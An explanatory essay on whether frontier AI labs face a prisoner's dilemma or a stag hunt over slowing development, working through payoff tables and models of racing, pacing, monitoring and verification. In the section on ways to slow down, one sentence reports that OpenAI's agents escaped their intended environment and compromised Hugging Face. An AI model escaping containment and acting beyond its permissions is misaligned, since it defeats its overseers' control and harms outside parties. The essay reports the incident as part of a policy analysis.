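# The prisoner's dilemma among AI labs: how restraint on pace changes with more developers and with developers indifferent to risk

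## The prisoner's dilemma as applied to AI labs

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all of them prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Game theorists have long used it to model price setting between rival firms and military spending between rival states. Many people now apply it to frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose AI models are among the most capable available. On this view, all the labs would be safer if they slowed down together, but each gains by pressing ahead, and a lab that slows down alone only gives up its place to a rival.

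Here, pacing means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than a developer could, so that safety work can keep up. Racing means advancing them as fast as the developer can.

### Two labs, two choices

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both serve a token sentence. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

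Game theorists label the four possible payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate. P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect, and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

In a game between two AI labs, cooperating means pacing development and defecting means racing. In this example, T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, measured in units of whatever a lab cares about, such as profit, influence or its own survival. Each cell below gives Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second.

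| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B paces, Lab A gets 3 by pacing and 5 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Lab A therefore does better by racing whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So both race and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had paced.

Lab A can determine its best choice from its own payoffs, without predicting what Lab B will do or knowing what Lab B wants. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an early application of such a table to AI companies, treats cooperation as rational when its expected value exceeds that of defecting, given the probability p that the other company cooperates. With the numbers above, pacing is worth 3p to Lab A and racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or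 1 + 4p. At p = 0.5, pacing is worth 1.5 and racing 3. At p = 1, where Lab A is certain that its rival will pace, pacing is worth 3 and racing 5. Racing is worth more at every value of p, so greater trust between the labs would not by itself make pacing the better choice.

Askell and colleagues nonetheless put trust first among five factors that favour cooperation, and this is right for the problems they had in mind. They define a collective action problem more broadly than a prisoner's dilemma, as any case where a company does better by defecting given what it expects the others to do. Under that definition, changing a company's expectations can change its choice. The other four factors correspond to the four payoffs (a higher R, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a lower T and a lower P), and only these can help in a strict prisoner's dilemma that the labs play only once.

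The dilemma also remains when the labs decide in turn, as they usually do. If Lab A pauses first, Lab B gets 3 for pausing too and 5 for racing, so it races. Lab A can foresee this, so it races from the start. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help first has no reason to return it, so neither helps the other and both lose their harvests.

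An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is an equilibrium because a lab that switched to pacing by itself would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. A lab could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by abandoning mutual pacing, so mutual pacing is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, and this one is, since each lab gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both paced.

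### One-shot and repeated games

So far each lab has chosen only once, which makes the game one-shot. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice repeatedly, and each knows what the others did before. Frontier labs look more like players of a repeated game, since they decide anew with each training run and each release. Repetition lets a lab base its choice on its rival's past behaviour. It can pace until the rival first defects and then race forever, or it can copy whatever the rival did last time. Racing then brings a gain now and a loss later, when the rival races in response. Labs are in a state of mutual restraint when each one paces because it expects the others to pace if it does and to race if it defects.

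That loss deters a lab only if the lab cares enough about later rounds. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 counts as 2.7 today if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes one round later. The discount factor can represent either impatience or the chance that there will be a next round, and the mathematics is nearly the same. As it approaches 0, the repeated game becomes the one-shot game, and as it approaches 1, the payoffs a lab would lose later count almost as much as what it can gain now.

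If both labs know which round of a repeated game is the last, they will race in that round, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they will race there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not behave quite like this. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in succession, the pair did not defect every time. The reasoning is still relevant to AI, because some people expect the contest to have a finish line, such as the first system that lets its owner leave every competitor behind for good. Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-shot game than an iterated one, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

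Repetition also makes the size of the payoffs matter. In the one-shot game only their order matters, so payoffs of 100, 3, 1 and 0 would give the same result as 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a repeated game, a larger temptation is harder to offset with later losses. Analysts usually also require R to be at least the average of T and S, so that steady cooperation is no worse than taking turns exploiting each other. The payoffs here meet this condition, since R is 3 and the average of T and S is 2.5. Repetition makes mutual restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because it is still an equilibrium for both labs to race in every round if each expects the other to do so.

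### What pacing means

A table with two choices is a simplification, since a lab can slow down a little or a lot. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each of two firms set any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety, meaning the state of research on controlling AI or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed between the two. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, both firms face a chance of disaster that stays the same or rises as the gap widens. For example, if safety advances at a speed of 0.4, a firm that starts level with it and develops at 0.4 stays level and runs no risk, while a firm that develops at 1 pulls ahead by 0.6 per unit of time.

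In the example, pacing also differs from halting. A firm whose capabilities keep level with safety never stops developing, while one whose capabilities are already ahead may have to pause until safety catches up, and can then resume. In this model, its existing capabilities continue to create risk during the pause.

In practice a lab has several ways to slow down. It can devote less of its compute, the processing power that AI development runs on, to research on new capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses this as its measure of pace, with racing labs set to put half of their compute into research. A lab can also postpone or interrupt training. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its own agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging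 Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote afterwards that he did not believe any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly "at maximum speed" for much longer. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend.)

A lab can also hold back a finished model. This is the most visible form of restraint and the hardest to interpret, because it delays what customers and rivals see but doesn't slow the lab's progress on capabilities if the lab trains its next model in the meantime.

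Slowing down and spending more on safety are different choices, though people often confuse them. They overlap because staff and compute used for safety cannot be used for speed. In a 2019 table by Askell and colleagues, a company cooperates by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which they say does not mean it should stop competing in research. In the calibrated model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, racing labs face a 75.0 percent risk of catastrophe. The risk falls to 53.6 percent if every lab must give 25 percent of its compute to safety but they keep racing, and to 4.1 percent if they all follow a single research share chosen to maximise their joint payoff. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show why a safety budget is a poor substitute for a slower pace when the danger comes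 mostly from speed.

### The framing in current use

The comparison moved from academic papers into the news in the summer of 2026. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because a joint slowdown might make AI safer, but a company or nation that slowed down alone could lose to its rivals. The article was prompted by "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies argued that no company can slow down alone. The statement asks for the means to slow development but, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, does not call for a stop or a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

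These remarks establish only two of the three inequalities that define a prisoner's dilemma. R exceeds P because everyone would be safer if all labs slowed down, and P exceeds S because a lab that slows alone faces defeat. Neither remark implies that T exceeds R, which would mean that a lab still gains by racing when all its rivals have slowed down. Without that third inequality, the game is a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the others cooperate and defecting is best if they do not.

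*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that if competitors hold back, a developer that accelerates gains a decisive first-mover advantage and may capture the entire market. This claim about markets is plausible where users, data and talent gather around the leader, but it could turn out to be false. Askell and colleagues cited research in which late entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can build on the pioneer's research and learn from its customers. They assumed a first-mover advantage to analyse the more pessimistic cases, but did not predict that there would be one.

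### What the comparison takes for granted

The conclusion that labs cannot restrain one another depends on the order of the payoffs, the number of labs, and whether they all fear the same disaster.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the order of the payoffs. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, and the players they have in mind are mostly states, above all the United States and China. They set out a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, which they attribute to advocates of racing, and note that only the ranking matters. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that winning may not bring the lasting dominance that makes it look so valuable. Both points lower T, the payoff for racing alone. They allow that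 racing may be warranted for an actor whose opponent is certain to race, so their case is strongest against the claim that racing is the better choice when the other side holds back.

The table also has only two players, fewer than there are labs at the frontier. The July statement drew signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Axios reported fears that a US slowdown would hand the lead to China, where models that anyone can download and run are closing the gap. A lab with one rival to watch can respond to it directly, but when there are five labs, one that starts racing to punish a defector also puts pressure on three others that may have kept the agreement.

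Both labs in the table prefer pacing together (3) to racing together (1), largely because both expect to suffer if something goes badly wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so a firm that slows down is protecting its own income. Some developers may fear disaster less than others. As Askell and colleagues observed, a less cautious company sees less harm in failing to reciprocate others' restraint, and cautious companies that know this have less reason to show any. For a developer that gives no weight to the chance of catastrophe, whatever part of the difference between 3 and 1 came from safety disappears. If safety accounted for the whole difference, that developer gains nothing by moving from joint racing to joint pacing, so other labs can't persuade it to slow down by offering to do the same.

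## The view that a few cautious labs can hold each other back

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Some economists argue that labs could keep to a slower pace without a government or a contract, as long as each expects its rivals to notice if it races and to race in response.

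### The threat of racing in return

Suppose that each of two labs paces until the other races, and then races for good. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. With a discount factor of δ, a lab that keeps pacing receives R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that races receives T once and P in every round after that, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good as racing when

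R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A lab with a discount factor of 0.9 values steady pacing at 30 and defection at 14, so it paces. At 0.4, pacing is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so it races. The threat to race is credible because once a rival has started to race for good, racing too yields 1 a round and pacing yields 0.

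The threat works better with only two labs, because each is more likely to notice when the other speeds up and knows whom to blame. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, the defector collects T for k rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The minimum discount factor then rises from 0.5 for k = 1 to 0.71 for k = 2 and 0.84 for k = 4.

Fear of a common disaster helps sustain restraint because a lab that races also endangers itself, which lowers both T and P. If T falls from 5 to 4 and P from 1 to 0, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.25. A larger payoff for racing alone has the opposite effect. If T rises from 5 to 6 and P stays at 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

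Apart from trust, the factors that Askell and colleagues think favour cooperation are changes in the four payoffs. Law and markets can change several of these payoffs at once. Fines and liability make it less profitable to neglect safety, whether or not the rival also neglects it, and customers who pay more for safe products reward a company that is careful alone. The loss from cooperating alone does not appear in the trigger formula, because a lab that expects its rival to hold back does not expect to be the only one doing so. That loss matters when a lab has to move first or doubts that the other will follow.

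A company has more reason to trust a rival that shows trust in it, and tends to withdraw its trust when the rival does. For this reason, Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness, which can stop a misreading from starting a spiral of retaliation. A strict trigger strategy, which answers a single defection with permanent racing, allows no forgiveness. They also concede that labs may disagree over what counts as defecting, or may underinvest in safety without meaning to. Either could set off permanent racing by mistake, which makes the threat dangerous.

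There is some evidence that people reply in kind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants, who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and had a higher immediate payoff, but it added to that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. In the fullest regressions, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round.

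Other results are less encouraging for the view. Players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks, and players made unsafe choices as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent. The findings on rivals' choices and race position also came from exploratory analysis, after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. The experiment provides little evidence about shared fear, since each player's risk affected only that player.

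### A race against a safety line

Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can show how danger builds up as labs pull ahead of safety research, which a table with fixed payoffs cannot. In the model, safety advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is a firm's top speed. Above the safety line, the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) is a base rate plus an amount that may grow with distance above the line.

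A firm's profit at any moment is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when both advance equally. Development costs nothing, so fear of disaster is the only reason to slow down. Each firm maximises its expected profits over time, discounted at rate r, which is higher for a less patient firm.

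The model compares two patterns of behaviour, or profiles. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, tied firms that are below the safety line race up to it and then advance along it at speed g. Tied firms a little above the line pause until safety catches up, but those too far above it race forever.

A firm that is behind always races, even in the pacing profile. Only the leader's capability affects the hazard, so the follower can raise its profit without adding to the hazard until it catches up. If the follower slowed down, the leader would also be less willing to wait. Waiting means giving up the lead, and the leader does so if a future in which both firms pace is worth more to it than staying ahead while the hazard grows. In some cases it races a little further before it stops.

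In the pacing profile, each firm bases its choice only on the current state of capabilities and safety, so neither has to remember who broke a promise. If one firm speeds ahead from a tie, its rival becomes a follower. Followers race in this profile, so the rival responds by racing even without an agreement to punish.

### When pacing is an equilibrium

The result has three cases, which depend on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which a race starting on the safety line would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise during the race.

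- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is how much faster both firms' profits grow when both race than when both pace. The upper cutoff is how much faster one firm's profits grow if it races when its rival is already racing. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth without relief from its rival's growth.

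One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations sets α to 2, β to 1, r to 3 and g to 0.5, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. Per unit of current profit, joint pacing from the safety line is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40, and joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h) = 1/(2 + h), where h is the effective hazard. The illustration sets h to 0.9, and the other rows follow from the same formulas.

| Effective hazard | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Which profiles are equilibria |
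|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing |

Tied firms jointly prefer pacing when the effective hazard is above 0.5, and pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same point. In the repeated game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, both labs prefer joint pacing at any discount factor, but they can sustain it only if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Tied firms don't face this extra requirement because a rival sees and matches a burst of speed at once, so the defector never gets a round of the temptation payoff, T. Ruling out the racing profile would take a higher effective hazard, above 1.0.

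A trigger strategy, in which both firms pace along the safety line but race forever after any departure, leads to the same condition. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each prefers that to joint racing.

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would rather race together than pace together. If joint racing made profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster than joint pacing, that cutoff would be an effective hazard of 5 percent a year, and the firms would not pace below it. The public might want them to slow down at a much lower hazard, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took harm to others into account.

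Faster safety progress favours pacing, because a firm that can develop faster without risk has less to gain from racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the line, both profiles are equilibria at a safety speed of 0.5. At 0.6 the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and only pacing remains an equilibrium. At 0.05 they rise to 0.95 and 1.9, and only racing does. Safety research would therefore make it easier for firms to restrain each other, as well as making a given model less dangerous. But when the hazard rises in proportion to distance above the line, the racing equilibrium can survive even if safety moves almost as fast as the firms can.

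Patience also favours pacing, but for a different reason than in the repeated game. A patient firm gives more weight to the later stages of a race, when the firms are further above the line and the hazard is higher. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the line, patience does not change which profiles are equilibria.

A firm can also benefit from pausing alone. Its rival becomes the leader and has its own profits to protect from disaster, and any care the rival takes protects the firm that paused. Fudenberg and Koh use this to derive a lower bound on each firm's payoff, and from that an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, if the discount rate exceeds α and safety moves at more than half of full speed.

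### How far ahead the labs already are

The pacing profile leads to pacing only from some starting points. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers above, the model's formulas imply that tied firms will wait for safety only if they are within about 0.06 of the line. Beyond that, they lose more by waiting than they expect to gain. If the hazard instead rises steadily with distance, at a slope that gives the same effective hazard, they will wait from as far as about 0.65. Whether labs already past the safe level are willing to stop therefore depends heavily on whether they believe that going further increases the hazard.

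Under the same constant hazard, a leader on the safety line waits for its rival if it is less than about 0.29 ahead, and otherwise races forever. Askell and colleagues judge, by contrast, that cooperation is harder when the frontrunners are close, because a small cut in safety can change who comes first. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the reward. If most of it goes to whoever finishes first, a close contest is more dangerous. If profits grow smoothly with capability, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader with a small lead loses little by letting its rival catch up.

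### What rivals cannot see

Labs usually know more about their own unreleased models than about their rivals'. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that capabilities become visible, earn profits and create risk only after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret during the lag, and by the time its rival responds, the rival cannot catch up as long as the first firm keeps racing.

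Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can be sustained at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the two, it can be sustained up to a maximum lag, as long as the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the numbers above, the formulas put that maximum at about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, it is only about 0.09, so firms that only slightly prefer pacing to racing can tolerate almost no secrecy. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, although this result uses a weaker definition of equilibrium that does not require threats to be credible after every possible history.

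They suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal progress. This is a sensible remedy for the problem they describe, but in other models openness can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops cannot restart, its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. If it travels quickly, both firms stop at some point in every equilibrium, but each would prefer to stop second.

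Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other may be a type that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. A modest improvement in detection can then remove the equilibrium in which both stop, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. Even faster detection restores it.

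*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, finds that openness about progress can also make a race more dangerous. In its model, two actors each choose once how much to invest in safety. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but invest less in safety if they learn that they are close. Openness raises the overall risk when a small lead nearly determines the winner, and tends to lower it when luck plays a larger part. An evaluator that confirms whether a lab has kept to an agreed pace therefore helps its rivals respond to defection, but one that publishes exactly how close the lab is to winning might encourage them to race.

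### A last round

The threat of future racing fails when both labs know which round is the last, but it can still work if they are unsure when that round will come. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lab whose discount factor would be 0.95 if another round were certain will still hold back as long as the chance that the current round is the last is no more than about 47 percent. At that chance, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.53, just above the required minimum of 0.5.

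Mutual restraint could break down if labs come to see the end of the race approaching, or see that racing can bring it about. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves this out because it has no finish line and both firms always have the same top speed. If capable AI speeds up the building of better AI, the leader's top speed may rise first. Askell and colleagues thought that gaps between companies would probably widen if development became extremely rapid, and that a company far enough ahead might be able to undermine its competitors. Mutual restraint would then be weakest at the stage when many people most want labs to slow down.

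### Two equilibria and no way to choose

Even where pacing is an equilibrium, racing often is too, and the models do not determine which one labs will end up in. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm is on the safety line with a lead of 0.1, under an effective hazard of 0.9, and its rival always races. The firm gets 0.345 per unit of its current profit if it races at once and 0.340 if it paces until the rival catches up and then goes back to racing, so it is better off never slowing down.

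That loss is small, however. By the same formulas, the slowdown is worth 0.370 if the rival also paces itself once the two are level, so the leader should try it if it puts the chance of that above about 17 percent. With a modest lead and good visibility, a lab could therefore test its rival's intentions without much trust. The case for slowing down weakens as the lead grows, because the leader gives up more and waits longer to see whether its rival will join it.

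Firms might also settle on something riskier than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that when a firm's profits respond strongly enough to its own progress, there is an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. This cannot happen with the numbers used here, but it shows that labs can cooperate in ways that don't improve safety.

### Two firms with the same fear

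Both firms in the model have the same profit function and the same reason to fear disaster, which may not be true of real labs. More than two labs are also at the frontier, and in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each additional lab strengthens the others' incentive to race. The case for mutual restraint is therefore strongest when there are only two labs and they can see each other's progress, believe racing could ruin them, and don't expect either to win outright.

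## The view that labs face a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma

The argument for mutual restraint assumes that a lab gains by racing while its rivals hold back, and that later punishment outweighs this gain. Some writers deny that the gain exists. If racing while the others hold back is likely enough to end in catastrophe, a lab that fears catastrophe will not want to do it, even if nobody would punish it.

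The game is then a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. In the letters used earlier, R now exceeds T, while P still exceeds S. A lab is no longer tempted to race when the others hold back, but it needs assurance, meaning enough confidence that they will.

### Grace's three races

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, has made this argument for several years. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compared three games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1 and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, so building is always better. In a "suicide race", everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, so nobody has a reason to. Few people are that pessimistic about AI, so she combined the two. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone loses 10, and otherwise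 the arms race pays out as usual. The expected payoffs are:

| | Player 2 holds back | Player 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Player 1 builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player now wants to do whatever the other does. With these payoffs, building alone becomes worthwhile if the chance of disaster falls below 45 percent. If it rises above 90 percent, holding back is best even when the other player builds. Grace acknowledges that she made up the numbers, and she concludes only that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race.

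In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace argues that labs may be racing even though it is not in their interest, which answers the obvious objection that they are plainly racing. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

The fact that labs race doesn't show that they are making a mistake, or which game they are in. Players who expect each other to race will do so in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab's willingness to stop if all the others stopped would be better evidence. Hassabis's remark that he would advocate a pause on those terms fits a stag hunt, although he risked nothing by saying it.

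### The threshold for building alone

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher worked out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt. Two players choose whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task. If neither builds, each gets 0. If only one builds, it loses control of its AI with probability q, in which case both players get D, a large negative number. Otherwise the builder gets W and the other player loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first AI finished affects the payoffs.

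Building alone is therefore worth (1 − q)W − q|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss. Holding back when the other player does too is worth 0. Building alone pays only if

q < W/(W + |D|).

The threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The table below sets W to 1 and D to −9.

| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
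|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Build alone (T) | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build (P) | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Hold back alone (S) | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5 percent the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20 percent they form a stag hunt.

The post replied to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments. Ash had written that a side that holds back cannot retaliate once its rival has a working superintelligence, so deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, the chance of doom has to be that high only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good.

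The formula does not include the harm from losing, which was Ash's main worry. A lab can lose only if its rival builds, and the threshold applies to a lab whose rival is holding back.

### Assurance instead of punishment

In a stag hunt, a lab gains nothing by racing first, so it will hold back if it knows its rival is doing the same. Its restraint does not depend on future rounds, and holds even if the lab is impatient or knows which round is the last.

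In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to a race between states, chiefly the United States and China. They call the game a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They distinguish commitment devices, which change the payoffs so that neither side gains by cheating, from verification, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets each side see whether the other is complying. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Verification can still work, because neither side wants to cheat unless it thinks the other is cheating.

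Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, however. With q at 20 percent in the table above, a lab that expects its rival to build gets −1.80 by building and −2.60 by holding back. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is at least (1 − q)W/(q|D|), which here is 44 percent. This minimum rises to 81 percent when q is 12 percent, just above the threshold, and falls to 11 percent when q is 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that verification can be far from perfect if both sides see the race as extremely dangerous.

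If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence a lab needs at q = 20 percent rises from 44 to 62 percent. Ash's worry can keep both sides racing, even though it cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how that happens. The United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes China has a 20 percent chance of building superintelligence if the United States does not, and it regards a Chinese victory as just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If inspections could lower the chance of China building to below 10 percent, the United States would hold back, at least if it cared only about avoiding the worst outcome.

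Inspections can reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because a project would need enormous data centres that outsiders could see and tell apart from most civilian AI. They think control of AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses look nearly the same. The labs' situation is closer to that of AI in general. Labs that slow down would still train and sell general-purpose models, so an inspector would have to tell permitted progress from forbidden progress inside the same buildings.

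### Pacing still leaves a race to win

The LessWrong formula has no term for losing because restraint there means that nobody builds. If labs only slow down, one of them may still finish first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the RAND Corporation, models such a case. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to develop it gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

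Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than the cost, c. If the gain is less than c, the game has the same two equilibria as a stag hunt. Suppose A is 10, B is 5, x is 0.3 and c is 1.2. The gain is then 0.2 × 5, or 1.0, which is less than c, so joint restraint is stable. If B falls to 1, the gain rises to 1.8 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

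Fear of losing can therefore tempt a lab to race when labs have agreed to go slowly, though not when they have agreed not to build. This weakens the stag-hunt view as an account of pacing, because a lab that greatly fears catastrophe may still want a better chance of finishing first.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In its models, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes make competition worse. Only adding cumulative existential and systemic risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

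### A disaster that strikes both sides

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared disaster does not slow a race. In his model, two players wait to deploy AGI, and whoever deploys first pays a cost I. If the AI is aligned, the first mover gets its value V and the other player gets nothing. If the AI is misaligned, both suffer the disaster. In the notation used above, moving first is worth (1 − q)V − q|D| − I, and following is worth −q|D|.

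The disaster term is the same whether a player moves first or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Moving first is better than following whenever V is above I/(1 − q), but the first mover expects a net gain only if V is above (I + q|D|)/(1 − q). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players there deploy even though they expect a net loss. A worse disaster widens this region without changing the incentive to move first. If q is 20 percent and I is 1, the region runs from 1.25 to 3.5 when |D| is 9, and from 1.25 to 26 when |D| is 99.

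Tan's algebra is right, but it is compatible with a stag hunt. In the LessWrong payoffs, too, the size of the disaster cancels when a lab's rival is certain to build. It matters only when a lab compares building with a world in which nobody builds, and Tan's follower never faces that choice because there is always a leader. Inside the suicide region, deploying has negative value by definition, so a player that was sure its rival would wait would prefer to wait too. Tan acknowledges this when he contrasts his model, in which the opponent accelerates by default, with that of Abraham and colleagues, which concerns the choice before a race begins. The disagreement is therefore about whether labs can still come to expect restraint from one another, which the cancellation does not settle.

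His objection is more serious near the end of a race. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would let a leader concentrate on safety while its rival was far from being able to deploy. But a lagging player that learns its rival is close to deploying may rush out an unsafe system to avoid total defeat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the LessWrong post quotes, similarly thinks any arms-control arrangement would be extremely unstable because "breakout" is too easy. Tan would pair monitoring with an agreement to share the winner's gains.

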